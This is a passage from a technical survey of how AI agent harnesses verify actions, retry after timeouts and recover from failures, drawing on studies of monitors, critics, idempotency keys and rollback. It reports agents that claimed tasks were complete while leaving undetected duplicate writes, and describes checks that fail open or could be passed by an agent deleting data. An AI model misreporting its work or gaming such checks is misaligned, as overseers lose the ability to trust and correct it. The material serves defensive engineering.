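Bouchekir and colleagues entered the harness in a public competition with 30 hidden tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. It succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, compared with 60.0% for the organisers' baseline, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only one more task than the baseline did. It did best (90%) on tasks that test whether the agent invents a capability or a value, where code only has to look something up. It did worst (50%) on ambiguous requests, where code can check that the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether the question was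 necessary. The harness used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with the baseline's 82,000, and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2, which is a long wait for a driver.

A model can also mistranslate a rule, and the code will then enforce the mistake every time. The in-car harness drops an executable rule if its arguments don't fit the tool, but a mistranslated rule can still pass this check. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, had a model draft the rules and then compared them with the policy by hand, clause by clause. This took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 formulas for each of three benchmarks.

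Soteria also checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The model writes the plan as a small program with branches, and an automated theorem prover tests every path through it. In one example, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. The model's plan looks up the reservation, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The prover rejects this plan because one path reaches the cancellation without checking whether any of the reservation has been flown.

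A check on the whole plan can enforce rules about later steps. One benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A check on the write alone can't enforce this rule, because nothing has gone wrong at that point.

Agents don't always follow their plans, so Soteria also has a monitor that tests each call against the same rules and blocks violations. On 50 airline tasks, the monitor had by far the larger effect on violations:

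| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4 mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable procedures | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

The full experiment also tested a model judge. Four models attempted 207 tasks each. Adding up the reported counts gives 305 violations with no guard, 249 with a model that judged each action, and none with Soteria. Two existing code-based monitors left 212 and 223, so using code does not by itself explain Soteria's result. Soteria's monitor decides what to block using the same formulas that define a violation, and He and colleagues corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. The result therefore shows that the monitor works as designed, but not that the formulas capture the whole policy.

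With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria also raised the share of airline tasks completed without a violation to 88.0%, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. It helped less on 43 office and file tasks, where the same model completed 8 with Soteria and 13 without any guard, although only 5 of the 13 were free of violations. Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation, which raised the model's cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. This kind of plan checking suits procedures that a company repeats often and can describe fully in advance.

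### Reading the state from a screenshot

Some agents operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, and a screenshot may be their only view of the result. A guard can often check the result more directly. If the agent saves a document, the harness can look for the file on disk instead of relying on a "Saved" message, which shows only how the program responded.

When only the image is available, it helps to decide in advance what each kind of action should change. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) gives its checking model a table of this kind:

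| Action | Expected change on the screen |
|---|---|
| Click a button or menu | A new dialog, tab or highlight |
| Toggle a setting | A different label, such as "Disable" instead of "Enable" |
| Type text | The text appears in the field |
| Export or save | A new file in the folder, a success message or a new window title |

If nothing has changed, the agent waits and looks again before repeating the action, since the program may be slow. *EchoPath* (2026) accounts for this delay in its verdicts, which are "succeeded", "progressed", "pending" and "blocked". A guard can treat "pending" as "unknown". "Progressed" doesn't mean "holds" either. For example, a Save dialog may have opened, but the file doesn't exist yet.

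*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trains a model to compare the screenshots before and after an action. The model converts both images into numerical features, subtracts one set from the other, and combines the difference with a description of the action. From this it estimates the probability that the action worked and names the likely error, such as a click on the wrong target. On Android tasks, its F1 score was 84.6%, compared with 66.2% for a critic that used the same language model but worked from text. The text critic did slightly better in one desktop test, perhaps because so much of a desktop's content is text.

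The training labels are a weakness. Qian counted every step of a successful run as correct, so the critic may have learned to accept mistakes that an agent later fixed.

The critic can also score a click in advance, but it then needs another model to predict the next screen. Qian recommends checking afterwards, when the real screen is available. A check at that point is too late for a button that sends a message or places an order. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses one critic before each action, to judge whether it is reasonable, and another afterwards, to judge whether it had the expected result. On 200 sampled steps, the two critics agreed with human experts about 89% and 90% of the time. However, even an accurate critic can lower an agent's success rate.

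### Testing the check itself

A bug in a check can make it approve everything. Gemini CLI has an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that five of the six paths through the code end in approval. If the model's reply is empty or garbled, or if the request fails, the call goes ahead. Two later safeguards would block the call if a checker crashed, but they never trigger because the feature has already turned the crash into an approval. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy check correctly denied a click, but the code that carried out clicks never read the decision.

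The in-car harness also ignores any check that crashes, so that a defective check can't block a good draft. That may be reasonable for a minor rule, but not for a check that protects an irreversible step. A team can test such a check by giving it an empty reply, a garbled reply and a timeout, and confirming that each time it returns "unknown" and the step does not run.

A check can also pass because there is nothing to check, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call *vacuity*. One of their accounting checks required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every entry. Another check looked for invented court cases in legal documents. It searched only for citations to a list of known law reports, so it never examined fake cases attributed to other reports. A check can prevent this by first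 requiring that the expected items exist, preferably by listing their identifiers.

*Self-attestation* is a different fault, in which the thing being checked supplies the answer. For example, the harness recorded which check made each decision, but it got that information from the check itself. Checking the Alex Turner message by display name would have the same fault, because the agent could edit that name.

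Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty checks in their own published catalogue, all of which had passed review. They found them by damaging correct work on purpose and counting how often a check still accepted it. Two rates describe the result:

α = P(check passes | the work is defective)

β = P(check fails | the work is correct)

Both are necessary, since a check that rejects everything has an α of zero. The repaired checks accepted none of 209 damaged examples, but when the team tried a new kind of damage, they accepted 23.3%. The first result therefore mainly showed that the repairs fitted those examples. The damaged examples should come from someone who hasn't seen the check, and some should stay unused until the check is finished.

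Retries make a high α more harmful, just as a long run makes a false alarm more likely. If α is 23.3% and the check judges each attempt independently, it has about a 55% chance of passing at least one of three defective attempts.

The same rates apply to a model judge. They suggest that a safe way to add one is to have the harness require both the code check and the judge to pass. Then α can't be higher than it was for the code alone, however bad the judge is, because text that tricks the judge into approving still has to pass the code check. But β can rise, because the judge may reject correct work.

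In the refund example, the harness would first check the address, the number of messages and the amount, and then ask the judge whether the text offers the refund. The code can't catch a message that refuses the refund, so for that part the guard is only as accurate as the judge. The team should test the judge on saved messages that offer refunds and ones that refuse them, and test it again whenever the model behind it changes.

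## Retrying when the check cannot tell what happened

When a write times out, the agent can usually check the environment to see whether the write took effect. The exception is a *late commit*, where the service is still working on the request when the agent checks. The agent finds no change and sends the request again, and both requests take effect.

As AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* points out, it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating it until an answer arrives. Exactly once is harder. Li tested nine models on this in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, which publish posts, charge customers, manage tickets, send email, store data and deploy software. There were twelve kinds of fault, and a ledger recorded every effect, including those that came after the agent had finished. Five of the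 faults matter most here:

| What the agent sees | What happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The service never ran the request |
| Timeout | The service ran it, but the reply got lost |
| Timeout | The service runs it 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Timeout | The service runs it between 40 seconds and 2 hours later |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and the service ran both copies |

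The last fault is called *redelivery*. The four timeouts look identical to the agent. To confirm this for the first two, Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the write had taken effect. The agent took the same first action after the timeout in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% of pairs in which the situation was identical.

### How a careful retry creates a duplicate

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. It checked before retrying but still posted twice. In the timeline below, the 90 seconds comes from the experiment, and the other times are illustrative.

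| Time | Event | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the post | 0 |
| 30 s | The call times out | 0 |
| 35 s | The agent lists its posts and finds none | 0 |
| 40 s | It sends the post again, and the call succeeds | 1 |
| 45 s | It lists its posts and finds one | 1 |
| 60 s | It reports that the task is complete | 1 |
| 90 s | The first request takes effect | 2 |

A stricter postcondition would not have helped. Even a check for exactly one new post would have passed at 45 seconds.

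Agents that waited before retrying often counted the wait from the error, when the original write might not have taken effect yet. On the simulated version of Weibo, a new post can take 180 seconds to appear in the list. An agent whose call times out at 30 seconds might wait 180 seconds and check at 210. But if the original write takes effect at 90 seconds, the post may not appear until 270. Among the late-commit runs, 123 agents waited at least a minute before sending the write again, and all 123 created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had used a source that lags and counted the lag from the error.

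### Why checking alone is not enough

Li proves that no cleverer way of checking fixes this. Suppose a write accepts no idempotency key, repeating it creates a second effect, and it times out at time t₀. In the *absent* case, the request never runs. In the *late* case, it runs at t₀ + δ. The agent follows some policy that depends only on what it observes, and in the absent case this policy always completes the task within time T. If reads lag by λ, the policy is then certain to create a duplicate in the late case whenever

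δ > T + λ

The proof has four steps:

1. In the absent case, the only way to complete the task is to send the request again, so the policy does this no later than t₀ + T.
2. In the late case, the original has no visible effect until t₀ + δ + λ. Every read before the retry therefore returns the same result as in the absent case.
3. Since the policy has observed the same things, it sends the request again here too.
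4. The original also takes effect, at t₀ + δ, so there are now two effects.

For example, if a policy always finishes within 10 minutes and reads lag by 2 minutes, any delay of more than 12 minutes causes a duplicate. This condition is stricter than necessary. Step 2 only requires the original to be invisible when the policy retries, so δ > T − λ is enough, which in the example means a delay of more than 8 minutes. A longer lag therefore makes duplicates more likely.

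The proof leaves a few options. The agent can accept that it won't always complete the task, and instead ask a person or report the outcome as uncertain. If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check. The polling function `check_after` can do this if `lag` includes Δ. If Δ is unknown, the function should return only "holds" or "unknown" after a timeout, since a missing effect could still arrive. A service could also offer a status query that shows whether the original request is still pending.

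Whether cancelling the original request stops it depends on the service. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* requires a server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation, but only recommends that the server stop the work as soon as practical. A request can therefore still take effect after the agent has cancelled it.

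### Why reusing one key works

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the client sends with a write. The service carries out the write at most once for each key and answers any repeat with the original result. Li's second proposition is that sending the same request with the same key until an answer arrives produces exactly one effect, whatever happened to the first attempt. The key prevents a second effect, and the retries continue until the service acknowledges the write. For this guarantee to hold for a batch of writes, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

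If LinkedIn had accepted keys in the timeline above, the retry at 40 seconds would have created the post. The original request would have arrived at 90 seconds with the same key, so LinkedIn would not have posted again. The agent wouldn't have needed to determine which request created the post.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's decision after a timeout by replaying it in every situation that fits what the agent saw. If a check has found nothing, the number of effects comes out like this:

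| The agent's decision | The request never ran | It is still in progress | It ran but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They consider a retry justified only if an idempotency key protects it or the evidence shows that the first attempt has had no effect and won't have one later. Any other retry may succeed, but only by luck.

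### Handling keys correctly

The service has to reserve the key when the first request arrives. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that looks for the key only among completed writes. In the LinkedIn example, the first request would pass that check at 0 seconds, and the retry would pass it at 40 seconds because nothing had completed. The first request would then take effect at 90 seconds without another check, so there would be two posts despite the matching keys.

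A team that runs its own service can store the key in the same database transaction as the effect, so neither exists without the other. *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) gives working code for this. If the database call times out, its server looks for the stored key before trying again. The server also stops any request after 60 seconds, partly because the work may continue after a client disconnects. A limit like this gives the team a usable Δ, as long as the request doesn't wait in a queue first.

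On the agent's side, the harness should create the key and keep it. Among retries that followed a late commit, Li found no duplicates in the 432 that reused the original key. In another 56, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of these retries led to a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate.

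A model can also pick the wrong key if it sees more than one. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues showed models the valid key together with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test used four artificial tasks with reasoning switched off, so it shows that this mistake is possible but not how common it is.

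Calculating the key from the content of the request is tempting, because the harness then has nothing to store. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use

k = hash(agent, type of action, payload, time bucket)

This has two problems. A retry gets a different key if the model rewords the message or if the clock passes into the next time bucket. And as *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns, a key based on content can suppress a repeat that the task requires, such as a second $20 charge for a second purchase. A random key for each intended action avoids both:

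```
def send_with_key(step, limit):
    if step.id not in journal:                 # first attempt only
        journal.save(step.id, key=random_uuid(), args=step.args)
    saved = journal.load(step.id)
    for attempt in range(limit):
        reply = call(step.tool, saved.args, key=saved.key)
        if reply.settles_outcome:
            return reply
        sleep(2 ** (attempt + 1))              # seconds
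    return UNKNOWN
```

The function saves the key before the first attempt, so a crash can't leave an attempt without a saved key. It also resends the saved arguments instead of letting the model write the call again. The payment company Stripe, for example, returns an error if a request reuses a key with different parameters.

The idempotency key has to be one of the tool's own arguments, because the identifiers that network software attaches to requests can't replace it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client to resend an interrupted request under a new request ID, so the server can't use that ID to recognise the repeat. MCP servers can label a tool as idempotent, but Model Context Protocol (2026) calls this label a hint, which clients must not trust unless they trust the server. The US National Security Agency's security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026),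 adds that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it entirely.

Services also differ in how long they keep a key. Chargebee, a billing service, detects repeats for 30 minutes. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* gives a period of at least 24 hours for the first version of its API, and Amazon Pay keeps keys indefinitely. A service has to keep the key for longer than the delay between the first request it receives and any repeat. If a retry succeeds after one minute and the original arrives after 40, a service that keeps keys for 30 minutes may carry out both. The same can happen if an agent resumes a stopped task the next day and sends the request again.

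Reusing an idempotency key prevents duplicates, but it may not settle whether the write succeeded. The first version of Stripe's API saves the first reply, even if it is a server error, and returns it to every repeat. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports tests with lost or delayed replies in which three baseline designs repeated an effect in 33 of 50 trials and the full design never did. When the researchers removed only the step that reconciles records after a crash, the system still suppressed duplicates but no longer resolved uncertain outcomes. A harness therefore needs a final check even for writes with keys.

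### How often agents created duplicates

Li counts six of the nine models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When a write succeeded but the reply was lost, these six duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. The duplication rate was 8% when the service returned a misleading server error for a successful write, 56% with late commits and 74% with redelivery. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of the six on late commits, at 25%.

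Redelivery is different because the agent gets a normal success message and has no reason to retry. Only an idempotency key on the first attempt prevents the duplicate. A check that counts the items afterwards can detect a duplicate, so the agent can consider undoing it.

All of these runs contained the fault, so the rates don't show how often agents create duplicates in ordinary use. If one write in 1,000 times out, and one timeout in ten is a late commit, a rate of 56% means about 56 duplicates per million writes. That may be acceptable for comments on a ticket but not for payments.

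The task instructions also included a sentence saying that every action should happen exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. The sentence is worth adding to any prompt for an agent that writes to outside systems, although it doesn't eliminate duplicates.

Li then tested two remedies on four models. The first was a guard in the harness that checks the environment before allowing a repeated write, attaches keys where the service accepts them, and blocks repeats it can't verify. The second changed the services so that every write accepts a key. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate. Its first row differs from the frontier figures because one of the four models was weaker.

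| | Lost reply | Misleading error | Partial batch | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 21% | 25% | 61% | 74% |
| Guard only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Keys only | 4% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The guard removed every duplicate where a check could reveal what had happened. It didn't reduce duplicates from late commits, as the proof implies. Adding keys without the guard lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault. With both the guard and keys, 99% of runs completed the task with no duplicates.

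The guard was harmful for one model, GPT-6 Sol, whose duplicates from late commits rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's messages said that a write would be verified before it was repeated. With the guard, the model asked the human operator less often after a late commit (3% of runs instead of 12%) and retried after a check more often (88% instead of 59%). A guard's message should therefore state that the outcome is unknown, without suggesting that a check will determine it.

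Automatic retries in client libraries are worse still. When Li had the client repeat timeouts and server errors up to three times, as many libraries do by default, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. Every time a reply was lost, the client duplicated the write before the model saw anything. A team should turn these retries off for any write without an idempotency key.

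### What waiting costs

Li also tested a harness that assumes a limit Δ on the delay. It waits until that limit and the read lag have passed, then checks before allowing a retry. The table gives the share of runs in which every required effect happened exactly once, and the average run length in simulated minutes.

| | Success, 90 s delay | Minutes | Success, 40 s to 2 h delay | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
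| Agent alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys and guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and its maximum length is available to the harness. A two-minute wait did better than keys, because some agents sent their first attempt without a key. With the variable delays, which usually lasted minutes but could last up to two hours, an hour's wait was long enough in only 82% of cases. Almost all the other runs in which the agent retried ended in a duplicate.

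A wait of slightly more than two hours would have covered every delay in this simulation, but a real service may have no such limit. The 84% depends on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will sometimes be too short if delays can be arbitrarily long. Li added the experiments on waiting and on universal keys after registering the original plan, so they are best read as exploratory.

### When a way to check makes things worse

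It seems obvious that an agent should do better with some way of checking a write than with none. In Li's runs with frontier models, the opposite was true. For writes that were unsafe to repeat, the share of runs with a duplicate depended on how the agent could look for the result:

| Way to read the result | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Always current | 28% |
| Lags behind | 31% |
| None | 13% |

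When agents had no way to check whether an action had gone through, they asked the human operator, who knew what had happened, in 87% of runs. When they had a source that lagged behind the actual state, they checked it in 89% of runs, found no record of the action, and trusted that result. Even when the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, agents that checked before retrying created a duplicate in 13.4% of runs with a lagging source, compared with 0.8% with a current one.

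The 13% figure is less certain than the others, because only one simulated service had no way to read its posts. The operator also always gave the right answer after 15 minutes, which is optimistic for a real on-call engineer. A read tool is still worth keeping when it lags, because an effect that does show up confirms that the action happened. The tool's description should state the lag. When Li deleted such statements, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of runs.

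Agents seldom detected the duplicates they had created. In 80% of the 1,279 main-experiment runs that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed and listed no operation as uncertain. The harness should therefore keep its own list of writes that timed out, add it to the final report, and count the effects again some time after the run ends.

### Choosing by type of tool

Some writes need no key because a repeat has no further effect. For instance, setting a ticket's status to "resolved" twice leaves it resolved. Such a write is still unsafe to repeat if someone else may change the value between attempts. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) gives an example from Bodega, a research system for replicated data. One client sets a value to 1 and times out, a second client sets it to 2, and the first client's retry changes it back to 1.

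A conditional write prevents this. The original request and the retry both require the version the agent read, so whichever arrives first changes the version and the service rejects the other. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, one type of operation had a precondition like this, and every baseline trial of it produced one effect followed by a rejection. Checking the version number is safer than checking the old value, because the value could change back before a late request arrives.

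If none of these protections exists, the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Let q be the probability that the original never ran and never will. A retry is then worthwhile if

q · cost of a missing effect > (1 − q) · cost of a duplicate

When the check cannot tell whether a page to an on-call engineer was sent, the agent should usually send it again, because a duplicate does little harm compared with a missed outage. If the uncertain action is a payment, a person should normally decide whether to retry it. The table below assumes that a duplicate would matter.

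| Type of tool | On the first attempt | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an idempotency key | Save a random key and the arguments, then send both | Resend both unchanged while the service still remembers the key |
| Accepts a condition | Include the version that the agent read | Resend with the same version. If the service rejects it, read the record to see whose change came first |
| Sets a fixed value that nothing else will change | No preparation | Resend, then check the value |
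| Shows the status of each request, including pending ones | Save the request's identifier | Resend only if the status shows that the request ended without an effect |
| Has no key, but a known limit Δ on delays | Record the time | Wait for Δ plus the read lag, check, and resend if the effect is missing |
| Has no key or known limit, but a readable result | Count the existing items | Continue if the effect appears. Otherwise treat the outcome as unknown and ask a person |
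| Has no key, known limit or readable result | Finish every other check first | Don't resend. Ask a person, or report the outcome as uncertain |

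## Choosing the fallback action

When a check fails, the harness can respond in many ways, from rereading the state to abandoning the task. The table lists eight fallbacks, roughly from least to most drastic.

| Fallback | What it requires | What it leaves unrepaired | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | A read-only probe | Everything in the environment | The probe reads the same outdated source |
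| Repair the missing precondition | An action that makes the condition true | Whatever made it false | The model repairs the wrong condition |
| Use another tool | A second route to the same result | Anything the first tool did | The substitute does something slightly different |
| Replan from the last verified subgoal | A list of subgoals that passed their checks | Effects of the abandoned steps | The new plan rests on the old mistake |
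| Restore a checkpoint | Saved files and context | Effects outside the checkpoint | It erases other people's later work |
| Compensate | An action that offsets the effect | Fees, and whatever people have already read | The compensating action fails too |
| Ask a person | Someone reachable who can decide | Everything, until the answer comes | Nobody answers, or the facts change first |
| Stop safely | A state that is safe to leave | The task | The agent stops halfway through a change |

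Starting with the cheapest is only a default. Let a be the cost of trying a fallback, s the probability that it works, and b the cost of the next one. Trying the cheap one first costs a + (1 − s)b on average, so it is worthwhile if

a < s · b

This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which is true of looking again but often false for retries and workarounds. Delay can also be harmful, so if an agent has sent money to the wrong account, the harness should try to recall the payment before it does anything else.

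### Repairing a missing precondition

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, tested a sequence of fallbacks on a simulated household robot. A language model, GPT-4o, writes a plan made of subgoals such as picking up a mug. About one subgoal in five (19.5%) fails, and the model then works through these stages:

1. **Importance.** The model decides whether the task needs the subgoal. If the robot can't clean a mug because the mug is already clean, it moves on.
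2. **Preconditions.** The model lists any actions that have to come first. The robot carries them out and tries the subgoal again.
3. **Workaround.** If nothing seems to be missing, the model looks for another way to get the same result.
4. **Final review.** If the task is still incomplete at the end of the plan, the model compares the scene with the task and adds what is missing.

The paper gives examples of preconditions and their repairs:

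| Action | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The robot's hand is full | Put the other object away first |
| Pick up an object | It is inside a closed container | Open the container |
| Place an object | The container is full | Empty it |
| Slice an object | The robot isn't holding a knife | Find a knife and pick it up |
| Open an appliance | It is switched on | Switch it off |
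| Clean an object | There is no space in the sink | Empty the sink |

The model infers these pairs from a description of the scene, whereas several earlier systems hard-coded them as rules. For a software agent with a few common failures, hard-coding is probably better, because the harness can create a missing folder or renew an expired login without calling the model.

With all four stages, the success rate rose from 24.9% to 36.5% on the benchmark's "seen" tasks and from 22.1% to 31.2% on its "unseen" ones. Both versions started from the same plans. A single prompt that asked the model to reason step by step about each failure reached 30.9% on the seen tasks. Removing stages gave these results:

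| Version | Success, seen tasks |
|---|---|
| All four stages | 36.5% |
| No importance check | 33.7% |
| No precondition repair | 32.0% |
| No workaround | 35.4% |
| No final review | 32.0% |
| No precondition repair or final review | 26.0% |
| No recovery | 24.9% |

Precondition repair and the final review account for most of the gain. Removing both lowers performance by 10.5 points, more than the sum of their separate losses (8.8 points), so they seem to catch some of the same failures.

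The model found a missing precondition in 93% of the subgoals that reached the repair stage, but only 14% of the subgoals it handled then succeeded. Farag and colleagues examined 30 subgoals that still failed after a repair. The model had chosen the wrong repair in only 4. In 16, the robot couldn't find an object, and in 10, the repair was right but the robot couldn't carry it out, perhaps because it was standing in the wrong place. By the formula above, a repair that works 14% of the time is worth trying only if it costs less than 14% of what the next fallback costs.

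The final review also relied on the simulator to report whether the task had succeeded. A deployed agent may lack such a signal, in which case it needs a postcondition for the whole task to trigger the review.

### Workarounds and new plans

Workarounds helped least in the household experiment, partly because the model changed the task. It suggested apples in place of lettuce for a salad, and when it couldn't find a chair for the remote controls, it proposed a sofa. Both substitutions failed the benchmark, though a person might accept them. The harness should therefore keep the original postcondition when the agent switches tools, and ask the user before relaxing it. It should also confirm that the first tool had no effect.

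Replanning from the last verified subgoal keeps the work that has passed its checks. The harness needs a list of the verified subgoals and should rerun their checks before resuming, since a later step may have broken an earlier result. It can check them in reverse order, as the robot Shakey's monitor did, and resume after the latest point where all the conditions for the remaining steps still hold.

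Starting from scratch is simpler but can destroy good work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe an agent that had to repair a library for astronomy files and produce a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. The agent repaired the library, then ran the catalogue generator in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files. They compared three ways to go on:

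- **Continue from the damaged state.** The agent made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. It met 9 of 10 requirements.
- **Start over with notes from earlier attempts.** Each of 26 restarts recovered the files but threw away the library repair. The last attempt met 8 of 10.
- **Return to the point just before the generator ran.** The agent kept the repair, got the original files back and ran the generator in the right mode. It met all 10.

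### Restoring a checkpoint

AgentRewind, the system behind the third result, saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files at every model call. The agent has one tool that lists earlier checkpoints and another that returns to one of them. To return, it must write a note about what it learned, such as which assumption proved false. The harness then restores the files, cuts the context back to the same point and adds the note. It copies the earlier tool results from a log instead of running those calls again.

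Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue in place | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's advantage was small on short tasks and larger on long ones. On an existing benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, it completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over. The tests also gave agents unusually good feedback, because a program checked every submission and described the first unmet requirement. An agent with weaker checks would often not know that it should go back.

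Without such a signal, the agent has to recognise the situation itself. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the agent to roll back when, for example, its recent actions repeat without progress, contradict something it has verified, or rest on an assumption it no longer believes. These are reasonable triggers, but they depend on the agent noticing its own error, so a failed check in the harness is a better trigger where one exists.

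### What a checkpoint doesn't cover

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. If the agent sent an email after the checkpoint, the email stays sent, but the restored context no longer mentions it, so the agent may send it again. Many rollback features have a similar limit. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores the state of a session but not the wider application's state or anything in external systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and even fewer could undo external effects.

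Duplicates are hard to detect afterwards because a restored agent tends to word its request differently. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that repeated actions got past duplicate detection in its experiments for this reason. The journal of idempotency keys and saved arguments must therefore stay outside the checkpoint, where a rollback can't erase it. The harness should also add to the restored context a list of external effects still in place.

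Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, extend rollback to some remote systems. Planarian saves the agent's files and running processes, together with its position in a log of remote calls. For a database, it wraps each change in extra statements that record how to reverse it. Cancelling order 42 could look like this:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO undo_rows SELECT 17, * FROM orders WHERE id = 42;  -- old row
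UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 42;
INSERT INTO undo_keys VALUES (17, 42);                         -- row changed
COMMIT;
```

The number 17 identifies the call. Because the statements form one transaction, the database can't make the change without saving the old row. To roll back, Planarian reverses the later calls, newest first, and then restores the files and processes. If Planarian can't make a request reversible, it rejects the request before it runs.

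Planarian added about 3%, including the rollback, to the completion time of 50 database tasks. On terminal tasks, where it saved the state after every tool call, it added about 1%. In a Mario game, an agent that could go back to earlier points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, but in two other games it scored only 1.4 times as much. Taking snapshots without going back also raised the score somewhat, perhaps because it changed the game's timing.

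The prototype can reverse only SQL changes, and it assumes that nobody else uses the same data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption is false. If another person edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs, and the procedure made no changes when the edits overlapped. In a database, dropping a table that the agent had created also removed a row that somebody had added later, even though the database then looked as it had before the agent started. An undo should therefore be a conditional write, which goes ahead only if the data is still as the agent left it.

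Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly reversible only if the harness has a full record of the old state, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their draft ratings cover 536 tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 tools rated above read-only, the lowest level, 115 are at the highest level, which includes any tool that sends content to outsiders. The ratings are rough, since a reviewer working with AI suggestions chose the same level for only 75 of the 148 tools he rated, and usually chose a higher one when he disagreed.

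### Correcting the belief behind the failure

Restoring the environment doesn't help if the agent makes the same decision again. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, new plans typically kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the loop returned. Zhuang and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
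| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than an agent that couldn't rewind. Without the note, the agent has no record of its mistake after rewinding and may well repeat it. Without the file restore, the agent's context describes the files as they were before it changed them, so the rollback gives it a new false belief.

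Planarian instead keeps the full history and adds a notice that the environment has gone back to an earlier state, along with what happened last time. This preserves more information but leaves the abandoned reasoning in the context. The 65.9% for the version that kept the old context suggests that removing it is better, at least for GPT-5.4 on these tasks, though Guo and colleagues didn't test Planarian's approach.

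The same applies to cheaper fallbacks. After a failed check, the harness could add a message like this to the context:

```
Check failed: folder "reports" should exist
Observed: no such folder in /home/ana/project
No longer valid: "created the reports folder" (step 12)
Still in place: email to Ana with a link to the folder (step 14)
```

The third line marks the old belief as wrong. The last line matters because the email now contains a broken link, which a new plan should fix.

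### Holding effects back

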